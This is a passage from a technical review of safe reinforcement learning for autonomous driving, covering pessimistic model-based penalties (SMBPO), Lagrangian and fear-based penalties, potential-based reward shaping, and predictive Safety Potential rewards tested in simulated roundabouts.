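So far the argument has assumed that Q-values are exact, which requires knowing how the world works. To allow for error, Thomas and colleagues use a model that outputs a set of possible next states, and they call it calibrated if the true next state is always in the set. The agent then plans for the worst member:

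pessimistic Q-value = reward + γ × (lowest, over the possible next states, of the best Q-value available there)

If the model predicts that the car ahead might brake, the agent values "keep speed" as though the car will brake. With a calibrated model, the pessimistic Q-value never exceeds the true one. The main theorem follows from this bound. If some action has a pessimistic Q-value of at least r_min / (1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic Q-value is safe, because the penalty keeps the pessimistic Q-value of every unsafe action below that threshold.

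The guarantee holds only if some action reaches the threshold. In an unfamiliar scene, the set of predicted next states must be large to be sure of containing the true one, and perhaps no action will then reach the threshold. Thomas and colleagues expect the condition to hold mainly in states similar to those the agent has already visited.

Their program, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), repeats these steps:

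1. The agent acts for one episode, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. The algorithm retrains a group of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and reward.
3. It recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards so far.
4. Starting from stored real states, it plays the current policy forward H steps, picking one of the networks at random for each step.
5. It updates the Q-values and the policy on batches that are one-tenth real and nine-tenths imagined. Every violating state, real or imagined, has the fixed value −C / (1 − γ).

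This avoids the outdated predictor in the highway studies, because the networks keep learning and the imagined driving follows the current policy. SMBPO also applies the penalty to the imagined violation, whereas the highway studies penalise the present action. Ordinary Q-learning then carries the penalty back step by step. Discounting shrinks it at each step, so the penalty must be as large as the formula requires.

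The theorem uses the worst case over the networks' predictions, but the program trains on their average. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

SMBPO also builds on soft actor-critic, a learning method that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, because it gives every action some chance of being chosen. A large enough penalty can make unsafe actions as unlikely as the engineer wants. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action is always safe, so a car that always took it would be safe in theory. The penalty also has to grow with the randomness bonus, or the bonus eventually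 outweighs it.

### A longer horizon and a worse forecast

The horizon should be at least H, or the lookahead may stop before an unavoidable crash appears. But a model that predicts several steps ahead uses its own output as the next input, so errors build up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the approximate growth as

error after H steps ≈ ε × L^H / (L − 1)

where ε is the largest one-step error and L, if above 1, is the most by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. Take ε = 0.1 m and L = 1.2 as illustrative values. The error could reach about 1.2 m after 5 steps, 3.1 m after 10 and 19 m after 20. In the highway scene, ordinary braking passed the three-step gap test by only 25 cm, so even a small error could turn a safe action into a false alarm.

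The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a bound under which the gap between predicted and real total reward grows only in proportion to the number of steps and the one-step error. SMBPO limits this error in the usual way, by starting many short predictions from real states instead of a few long ones. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better.

Longer horizons sometimes work better, however. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents on fixed sets of recorded data with predictions of 64 to 512 steps. They ended each prediction when a group of models disagreed too much. Versions with short horizons failed because they badly overestimated Q-values. A short prediction relies heavily on the Q-value at its last state to estimate all later rewards, while a long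 one replaces more of that estimate with predicted rewards.

The method was competitive across 33 datasets, none of which involved traffic. A driving agent could use the same stopping rule to look further ahead in steady traffic than at a chaotic junction. But the models' predictions tend to diverge in unusual scenes, so the lookahead might be shortest where a hazard is most likely.

### Tests on four simulated robots

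Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward, minus a small amount for effort. The cheetah committed a violation if its head touched the ground, and the other robots did if they fell over. Any violation ended the episode. The standard versions of some tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays up, but the researchers removed it so that the reward didn't already encourage safety.

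"Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future" tests each algorithm with five random seeds and plots the return (total reward per episode) against the number of violations so far. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 10, SMBPO matched or beat the return of four model-free safety methods with a fraction of their violations. The paper shows these results only as curves and gives no exact figure for the reduction in violations. The competing methods' settings were tuned separately for each robot, while SMBPO needed little tuning.

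The most useful comparison is with the same algorithm with the penalty set to zero (C = 0), which learned about as quickly but had more violations. Both versions used the same kind of model and the same short predictions, so the difference in violations comes from the penalty.

Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of penalising *predicted* violations, because SMBPO penalises real ones too. Isolating it would require a third version that uses the same model but penalises only real falls.

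Raising the failure penalty C by hand led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots were slower to learn to move forward. A larger penalty is harmless in theory for an optimal policy, but it evidently hinders an agent that is still learning. Training was also slow, with a single run taking up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

### When the outcome depends on chance

None of these robots had to deal with other drivers, whose behaviour is partly a matter of chance. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension. They call an action p-irrecoverable if it leads to an eventual violation with probability at least p, even under the best possible driving afterwards. They then assume that a violation follows such an action within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main condition on the penalty becomes

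C × (q × γ^H − p) > 1 − q × γ^H

The right-hand side is positive, so a penalty can satisfy this only if q × γ^H is larger than p. But the appendix also states that q cannot exceed p. Since γ^H is less than 1, no penalty of any size would then work.

The sketch works if there is a clear gap between how often safe and dangerous actions lead to violations. Suppose a safe action leads to a violation less than 1% of the time, while a dangerous one does so within ten steps at least half the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, C must then exceed about 5.0, compared with 1.87 when outcomes are deterministic. Without such a gap, a larger penalty lowers the value of the safe action nearly as much as that of the dangerous one. Thomas and colleagues ran no experiments on this case.

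Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a different formula for tasks in which chance plays a part, there is no discounting, and the agent must reach a goal:

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the largest expected number of steps the task can take. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. It ranges from 0, when they have no effect, to 1, when the task has no randomness. With rewards between −1 and 0 and a diameter of 100, the penalty is 100 when controllability is 1 and 1,000 when it is 0.1.

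Both quantities are hard to measure, so the practical algorithm uses the spread between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried fixed penalties of up to 5 in a small grid with a lava square, where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to more falls into the lava, and large ones slowed learning.

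Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider an agent that receives a reward between −1 and 1 per drive, or −r if it crashes. If the probability of a crash is p, crashes lower the average reward by about p × r. When p × r is tiny, the agent may accept the risk of a crash to complete more overtakes. To limit crashes on real roads to one in a billion drives, r must be much larger than a billion.

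The variance of the total reward, however, is roughly p × r². With a crash probability p of one in a billion per drive and a penalty r of ten billion, the variance is about 100 billion, and the learner encounters one crash per billion drives on average. The rarity problem that Liu and Feng describe therefore gets worse as the penalty grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the reward at all. In their design, the agent learns to choose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or giving way, and a separate planner with fixed safety rules chooses the path.

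This is consistent with the limit of 0.11 in the table, which applies when an unsafe action always leads to a violation within ten steps. On the road, however, a reckless overtake usually succeeds. Penalising predicted near-misses would ease the variance problem because near-misses are much more common than crashes. If one drive in a thousand had a near-miss and the penalty were 10,000, the variance would be about 100,000, but the agent would then learn to avoid near-misses rather than crashes.

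### Adjusting the weight during training

If risk can't be eliminated, the engineer has to accept some level of it, and a fixed penalty is poorly suited to keeping the agent at that level. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the risk, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, it does equally well either way, so the penalty doesn't steer it towards 10%.

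Lagrangian methods let the engineer set the acceptable amount of danger instead of the penalty. The agent maximises its return minus a weight, λ, multiplied by the cost, which could be the number of near-misses per drive. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − permitted cost), but never below zero

If the limit is two near-misses per drive, the agent has five and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3.

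This rule tends to overshoot. The weight keeps rising while the agent exceeds the safety limit, so it is too high by the time the agent complies. The agent then becomes over-cautious, the weight falls, and violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports this oscillation and reduces it with a standard PID controller, which also responds to how far the agent currently is from the limit and how fast that gap is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that includes both earlier rules as special cases, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

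But automatic adjustment doesn't reliably find a good weight. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the basic and PID rules with the best of 25 fixed weights on eight simulated tasks, and no method was consistently best. In one task, a robot had to reach goals while keeping its cost below 10. With the PID rule, its return was 22.3 but its cost was 27.5. With the basic rule, its cost was within the limit, at 9.1, but its return was only 6.6.

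The rule that adjusts the penalty weight also has settings to choose. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that one Lagrangian method's success rate and safety cost on the MetaDrive driving simulator depended heavily on how fast the weight could change.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a penalty for the model's uncertainty rather than for predicted near-misses. Their method, CAP, adds κ × u to the predicted cost of each action, where u measures the model's uncertainty and κ is a weight. An action can therefore have a high adjusted cost because the model predicts danger or because it has little data on the situation. After each episode, CAP raises κ if the real cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

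For tasks with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that, with a large enough added penalty, any policy that meets the limit in the model very probably also meets it in reality. But the required penalty can be so large that no policy meets the limit, so they adjust κ from experience.

Across 100 random versions of a small grid task, CAP never broke the limit during training, but variants of CAP with a fixed κ did. On the simulated cheetah with a speed limit, CAP exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes and reached a final return of 1,456. A standard Lagrangian method reached a similar return, 1,437, but needed ten times as many steps and exceeded the limit in 108 of its 1,000 episodes.

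The test closest to driving was a top-down racing game in which the car was never supposed to skid. CAP still skidded in about 93 of 200 episodes. The Lagrangian method skidded in 101 episodes over the same number of steps and didn't learn to drive the track. With κ fixed at 10, CAP hardly learned to drive either, and with κ at 0 or 0.1 it skidded far more. The game has no other traffic, and CAP uses its model to plan every action, even after training.

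## When a danger penalty changes which policy is best

A penalty large enough to deter crashes can also deter useful driving that would never have led to one. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a junction without traffic lights, and ignore discounting. Crossing earns 10 but takes the car through five steps that the predictor flags as dangerous, although all five are safe. Waiting earns 0. With a penalty of 1 per flagged step, crossing earns 10 − 5 = 5, so it is still better than waiting. With a penalty of 3, it earns 10 − 15 = −5, so the best policy is to wait forever.

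More training can't stop the agent from waiting, because waiting maximises the penalised reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that mixing shaped and safety rewards can also leave an agent stuck behind other cars at low speed.

The best policy changes at a penalty of 2, which is the reward for crossing divided by the number of flagged steps. A longer prediction horizon can lower this threshold, because the predictor starts flagging earlier and so flags more steps. At a penalty of 1.5, crossing earns 2.5 with five flagged steps but −0.5 with seven.

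The 2019 highway algorithm of Baheri and colleagues is even more sensitive. When it flags a step, the target from the collision buffer is the penalty alone, which leaves out the 10 points for crossing. If training draws the penalised and ordinary copies of each step equally often, each flagged step halves the value of everything after it and subtracts half the penalty. Five such steps reduce the 10 points to 0.31, and any penalty above about 0.32 makes waiting the better choice.

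### Extra rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out their theorem and its proof. The engineer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential. For each move, the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

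where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse holds too.

The reason is that almost everything cancels when the agent adds up its discounted rewards. For a drive of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each positive term except the last reappears with a minus sign on the next line, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the general result for a drive of any length N, which is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

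The agent can't change its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The other term goes to zero in an endless drive with discounting. In a drive that ends, the engineer has to remove it by setting the final state's potential to zero. The Q-value of every action in a state s then changes by −Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

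### The junction with a repaid penalty

To apply this to the junction, give each of the five flagged states a potential of −3 and every other state a potential of 0. Both methods charge the agent 3 points for entering the zone, but only the potential-based one pays them back:

| | Plain penalty of 3 | Potential-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the first flagged state | −3 | −3 |
| Four moves between flagged states | −12 | 0 |
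| Leaving the last flagged state | 0 | +3 |
| Reward for crossing | +10 | +10 |
| Total | −5 | +10 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the car is penalised 2.7 for entering the zone, and rewarded 0.3 for each move inside it and 3 for leaving. After discounting, these amounts also sum to zero. Without discounting, the theorem requires every policy to reach an end state eventually, so it doesn't cover a car that waits forever. A time limit on the drive ensures that every policy reaches an end state.

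The plain penalty can't be written as a potential-based term. Suppose the ego vehicle closes in on a slower car until the predictor flags the gap, then drops back to the state it started from. Without discounting, potential-based terms add up to zero around this loop, because the first and last potentials are the same. The plain penalty is negative when the predictor flags the gap and never positive, so its sum around the loop is negative.

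Rewards for good behaviour can fail in the same way. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on each lap.

### What happens at a crash

Because final states must have a potential of zero, the agent gets its 3 points back if the car crashes inside the danger zone. The ordinary crash penalty therefore has to deter crashes on its own.

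Grześ shows that an agent can prefer a worse outcome if the potential of a final state isn't zero. In his example, an agent can end an episode in one state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor above about 0.1, the agent prefers the state with no reward. The final potential must also be zero when a time limit ends a drive, as in the highway study by Nageshrao and colleagues. A car in the danger zone at the last decision would need its penalty repaid there as well.

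A potential-based penalty therefore can't make the best policy safer than the ordinary reward already makes it. If the crash penalty is too small to rule out crashes, the best policy will still take the risk. To correct a reward that undervalues safety, an engineer needs a penalty that changes the best policy.

A potential-based penalty can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are shifted by the potential. At the junction, the learner therefore starts with low Q-values for the flagged states and revises them after a few safe crossings.

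### Look-ahead advice

A potential that depends only on the state gives every action in that state the same starting value. Lookahead gives more specific information. In the highway scene, for example, ordinary braking passes the gap test at 40 m while keeping speed fails it. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore let the potential depend on the action too. In their look-ahead advice, the extra reward is

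γ × Φ(next state, next action) − Φ(current state, current action)

The sum still telescopes, but the remaining term, −Φ(current state, current action), now differs between actions and can change their ranking. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by having the agent choose the action with the highest sum of learned Q-value and potential, which keeps the best policy the same.

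Suppose braking has a true value of −2 and accelerating has a true value of −5. To discourage accelerating, the engineer gives it a potential of −4 and gives braking a potential of 0. The learned Q-values will be −2 for braking and −5 − (−4) = −1 for accelerating. Adding the potentials back gives −2 and −5, so the agent brakes. If the engineer forgets that step, the agent accelerates, because the penalty has raised the Q-value of accelerating above that of braking.

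Early in training, when both learned Q-values are close to zero, the potentials alone make the agent favour braking. However, the agent needs the potential each time it chooses an action, even after training. The deployed car must therefore keep the predictor or have the predictor's output copied into its policy, unlike a car trained with an ordinary predictive penalty.

*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) also describes a look-back version, which needs a similar correction.

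### Predictors that change during training

If the potential comes from a learned predictor, it changes whenever the predictor does. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that shaping with a changing potential still leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the potential that state had when the agent arrived. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. A driving system could do the same by using the negative of the predicted danger as its potential.

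Converting an existing per-step penalty into this form is harder. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a second value function from the advice and using it as the potential. They claimed that the best policy would not change if this function started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The term left over from the telescoping sum is the potential's current value, not its starting value, and it depends on the action. When they corrected for this term, the best policy stayed the same but good advice no longer sped up learning.

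Their alternative is to keep the advice in its plain form and fade its influence to zero before training ends. At the junction, an agent trained this way would wait at first. It could start crossing once the penalty fell below 2 per step, if it was still exploring enough to find out that crossing had become worthwhile. By the end of training, the reward would no longer discourage near-misses.

The theorem covers only the best policy, which an agent with limited training may never find. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Their own method beat an agent that simply kept its exploration bonus, but none of the earlier methods did, including the fading one. Their method adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which action looks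 best according to the agent's estimates of the game's own reward. A penalty of 3 at the junction would trigger such an adjustment if the agent had already correctly estimated the value of crossing.

*RECREG* (2026), a study of safety rules in reinforcement learning, reports that an automatically built shaping potential made one algorithm collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A different shaping scheme improved both the safety and the reward of the same algorithm.

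### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues keep the plain penalty but limit how much reward the agent can lose because of it. Their method starts from a set of known catastrophe states, such as collisions. A danger state is one from which the agent could reach a catastrophe in fewer than a set number of steps, called the fear radius. Together, these states form the danger zone, and Lipton and colleagues assume that the best policy rarely enters it.

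The fear radius also sets how many of the states before a catastrophe count as dangerous when the fear model is learning. With F as the fear model's score for a state, between 0 and 1, the learning target becomes

target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value available in the next state) − λ × F(next state)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If the episode ends, the target is the reward minus λ. The algorithm raises λ gradually from zero because this makes training with large values of λ more stable.

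Lipton and colleagues describe the score as the probability of a catastrophe within the fear radius, but their training method inflates it because half of each training batch consists of danger states, however rare those are in driving. If 1% of visited states precede a crash, a classifier that fits these batches perfectly gives a score of 0.5 to a state with a 1% chance of leading to a crash, and about 0.84 to a state with a 5% chance. A manoeuvre that usually succeeds can therefore receive most of the full penalty.

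### How much reward the penalty can cost

The first theorem puts an upper limit on the loss. Let ε be the share of its time that the best policy spends in the danger zone, and suppose the fear model is exact, with a score of zero outside the zone. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the policy that is best without the penalty and score it with the penalty. It loses at most λ per step in the zone, so its average reward falls by at most λ × ε.
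2. The policy that is best with the penalty scores at least as well under the penalised reward. Its penalised average is therefore no more than λ × ε below the original best.
3. Now remove the penalty. That can only raise the second policy's average, so its ordinary reward is also within λ × ε of the original best.

If the best policy never enters the zone, ε is zero and the penalty costs nothing.

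Suppose each drive at the junction lasts 20 steps. An agent that crosses earns an average of 0.5 per step and spends a quarter of the drive in the zone. With a penalty of 3, the theorem allows a loss of up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per step, which is more than the 0.5 available. The agent waits, so it loses the full 0.5. With a penalty of 1, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.25, but the agent still crosses and loses nothing.

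### Why dense traffic strains the assumption

A state counts as a danger state if a crash can happen within a few steps, even if one is unlikely. Few states qualify on an empty road, but most may in dense traffic.

If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 m, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² while the front car brakes at 4 m/s², they collide after about 1.8 seconds, which is within four half-second steps. With a fear radius of five steps, steady driving in a tight queue therefore counts as a danger state. To merge into such a queue, the ego vehicle has to pass close to at least two cars, so even a perfect driver would spend the whole manoeuvre in danger states.

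Suppose a route through heavy traffic keeps the best policy in the zone for 60% of its time. With even a modest fear factor of 0.5, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.3 per step, when the highest possible reward per step is 1. This is only an upper limit, so the agent may still merge, but the theorem no longer rules out an agent that stays on the slip road.

The fear model learns only from crashes that happened, so its danger zone may be smaller than the formal one. But an agent early in training crashes in many merges that it would complete once trained. The states from those crashes stay in the fear model's store of danger states, so the model may keep penalising merges after the agent has learned to do them safely. Lipton and colleagues didn't test this in traffic.

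Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) address part of the problem in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. They also subtract λ times a predicted fear score, but they only require the agent's average fear to stay below a chosen limit. An agent could therefore accept some fear to cross the junction and still stay within the limit. The limit would have to be higher on a route with many merges than on an open motorway.

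Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, criticise an earlier driving method, FNI-RL, for basing fear on the current state alone. Two similar-looking scenes then get similar fear scores, even if a neighbouring car is about to turn in only one of them. The new method predicts how the ego vehicle and its neighbours will move next and calculates fear from that prediction.

### When the fear model makes mistakes

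The second theorem covers a fear model that learns from N labelled states and makes some mistakes. It compares the resulting agent with one trained on a perfect fear model. If both use the true discount factor, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss is at most a constant multiple of

λ × (VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / N

The VC dimension measures how many different label patterns a type of classifier can fit. The loss shrinks to zero as the data grow, and doubling the fear factor doubles the limit on the loss. False alarms and missed hazards count equally.

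This is far from a practical guarantee. The proof's limit on the classifier's error rate includes a constant of 3,200, so the guarantee requires a lot of data. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 320 million labelled states. The theorem also measures the loss relative to an agent with a perfect model of the danger zone, and that agent may already be refusing to merge.

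The labelled states also have to resemble those the trained agent will visit. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for how much the visited states change between one update of the fear model and the next. This term would be large for the predictor in the highway studies, which was trained only once, on an earlier agent's driving.

The full theorem also covers an agent that plans with a smaller discount factor than the true one, which makes it less sensitive to the fear model's errors. If the true factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, the fear model's part of the limit falls to a tenth of its size. But ignoring distant rewards adds a loss of up to 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1, so the smaller factor helps only if the fear model is very poor.

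### Tests in simple games

Lipton and colleagues compared a standard deep Q-network with an otherwise identical one that had intrinsic fear. They used two small control problems and three Atari games:

| Task | Fear radius (steps) | Fear factor | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | No more deaths after 14 runs at most |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | Not stated | Far better than the standard network |
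| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | More reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | More reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | Rapid learning, while the standard network earned nothing |

In Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill moves left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the top. The standard network quickly learned to stay near the top, but with further training it began to move right all the time and repeatedly fell off. A more cautious player that stays slightly further from the edge earns only slightly less. The theorem does little to explain the danger penalty's success, though, because with a fear factor of 40 and rewards of at most 1, its limit is informative only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone.

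In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only during the last five moves before a failure, so the penalty fell almost entirely on states where the agent could no longer save the pole. With a radius of 20, the agent had time to react. In the more successful runs, the fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate warnings helped.

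In these small problems, they also tried replaying catastrophes more often during training without adding a fear penalty, but this didn't improve on the standard network. The result is relevant to the highway studies by Baheri and colleagues, in which lookahead changed both the penalty and the mix of training examples. The mix could still matter more in traffic, where dangerous scenes are more varied.

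In the Atari experiments, each lost life counts as a catastrophe. In Seaquest, where the player shoots fish under water and must surface for oxygen, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which the extra points outweighed the extra deaths. A fear factor of 0.5 would not prevent that if a risky move scored enough points.

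Freeway most resembles the junction, since the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. The standard network explored at random and never scored in the few thousand episodes it was given. Lipton and colleagues credit the fear penalty with giving the other agent something to learn from before its first successful crossing. The penalty evidently didn't stop that agent from crossing. However, a collision only sends the player back to the start, and the traffic doesn't react to the chicken's movements. The paper gives most results as curves, without exact catastrophe rates.

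### Fear thresholds and freezing

The threshold at which a fear signal becomes a penalty also affects behaviour. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues studied this in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), using Sidewalk, a simulated world in which an agent must walk along a pavement to a goal. If it steps into the road, the episode ends without any penalty, so the ordinary reward doesn't signal the danger.

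They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the road and 38 of an agent moving safely. The learning agent received a penalty when its last few views resembled the dangerous sequences by more than a threshold. At a low threshold, even a loose resemblance was enough. Another version compared single images instead of sequences. The ordinary reward was higher the sooner the agent reached the goal, and an episode lasted at most 150 steps:

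| Agent | Average episode length | Highest ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear penalty | 115 | Never reached the goal |
| Fear from single images | 61 | 0.028 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.057 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.026 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.082 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a low threshold keeps the agent alive longer but can stop it from exploring, which they compare to an animal freezing in fear. They also conclude that a high threshold lets the agent take more risks and reach the goal more often. The table only partly supports these conclusions. The middle threshold produced the longest episodes, and the agent with the lowest threshold reached the goal more reliably than the agent with the middle one. With five runs per setting and overlapping error ranges, the order could be due to chance. None of the agents learned the task,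 as their average reward was at most 0.001. An earlier method that started from an optimal policy averaged 0.769.

The effect was clearest in the single-image version, which gave the agent a small penalty at every step, wherever it was. Only ending the episode stopped the penalties, so the agent learned to head for the road. Its episodes were about half as long as those of the agent with no fear penalty.

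A driving agent could learn the same thing in traffic so dense that the fear model flags every state. The target used by Lipton and colleagues subtracts λ once for a crash and λ × F for each step of driving on. Suppose F stays at 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the ordinary reward is zero, the highest it can be in the Ford studies. The discounted penalties for driving on indefinitely then add up to 0.5λ / (1 − 0.9) = 5λ. The agent would do better to crash at once, unless the ordinary reward included a separate crash penalty of more than 4λ.

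## Predictive penalties compared with other safety rewards in driving simulators

The most direct way to measure a safety reward's effect is to train two agents that differ only in that reward and compare how they drive. The comparison has to measure progress as well as collisions, because an agent can avoid collisions by waiting at a junction forever.

Many driving agents still learn from a crash penalty alone. In *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, the agent loses 5 points for a collision and nothing for a near-miss. Others add a term for time-to-collision (TTC). In *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout* (2023), this term lies between 0 and 1 when TTC is above 3 s, turns negative below that, and approaches minus infinity as a collision becomes imminent.

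*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) studies the opposite task, rewarding simulated road users for creating dangerous encounters with the ego vehicle. Its results give some evidence that adding rewards for closeness and low time-to-collision (TTC) to a collision reward helps a lot. With all three rewards, the road users scored 0.71 on the study's collision measure. The score fell to 0.51 without the TTC term and to 0.40 without the closeness term, although the error ranges overlap.

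### Forecasting where paths overlap

*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025), from Yonsei University in South Korea, tests a predictive term called Safety Potential in a CARLA roundabout. The rationale is that distance and TTC depend on the current geometry and often miss how an encounter between several vehicles will unfold. Safety Potential forecasts how much the vehicles' paths will overlap over a short horizon and weights that overlap by time.

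The idea comes from the Safety Force Field, a safety model developed by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its core rule, according to NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, is that road users should apply a safety procedure before it is too late. Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, explain how to turn this into a number. Each vehicle has a claimed set, which is the space its possible trajectories would cover if it followed its safety procedure. A smooth function C describes the set and is zero outside it. For vehicles A and B,

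safety potential = ∫ C_A(x) × C_B(x) dx

The product is zero wherever only one vehicle has a claim, so the integral roughly measures the area that both would need.

A forecast over several steps gives one overlap per step. A simple time-weighted score adds them up:

risk = w₁ × overlap₁ + w₂ × overlap₂ + … + w_k × overlap_k

Suppose, for illustration, that the first weight is 0.8 and each later weight is 0.8 times the one before. An overlap of 5 m² then adds 3.2 to the score if it is two steps away, but only about 0.8 if it is eight steps away.

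To see how this differs from TTC, suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from the point where it joins the roundabout, and a car already in the roundabout is 24 m from the same point. Both are doing 8 m/s, so they will reach it half a second apart, and a TTC that requires them to be there at the same instant is infinite. But if each car is 4 m long, the second arrives just as the first clears the point. A forecast that follows the curve of the road and allows for a little braking would show an overlap.

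Suk and colleagues trained a network to predict the accelerations that make up each vehicle's claimed set, and a simple controller used the resulting safety potential to choose the ego vehicle's acceleration. In a simulated town with 50 other vehicles, the car averaged 1.40 arrivals per run and 2,495 steps without an accident, compared with 0.92 arrivals and 1,690 steps for CARLA's built-in autopilot. Suk and colleagues didn't use the safety potential as a reward, but they proposed doing so with reinforcement learning in future work.

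A safety potential subtracted from the reward at every step is a plain penalty rather than the potential-based shaping its name suggests, so it can change which policy is best.

### Results in the roundabout

The agent controlled the throttle and brake. The Safety Potential study compares the predictive term with three alternatives, and the differences it reports give these rates:

| Safety term in the reward | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Neither (%) |
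|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00 | 21.75 | 0.25 |
| Distance | 81.00 | 12.50 | 6.50 |
| TTC | 88.25 | 10.25 | 1.50 |
| Safety Potential | 94.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Safety Potential therefore had 18.75 percentage points fewer collisions than no safety term, 9.5 fewer than distance and 7.25 fewer than TTC.

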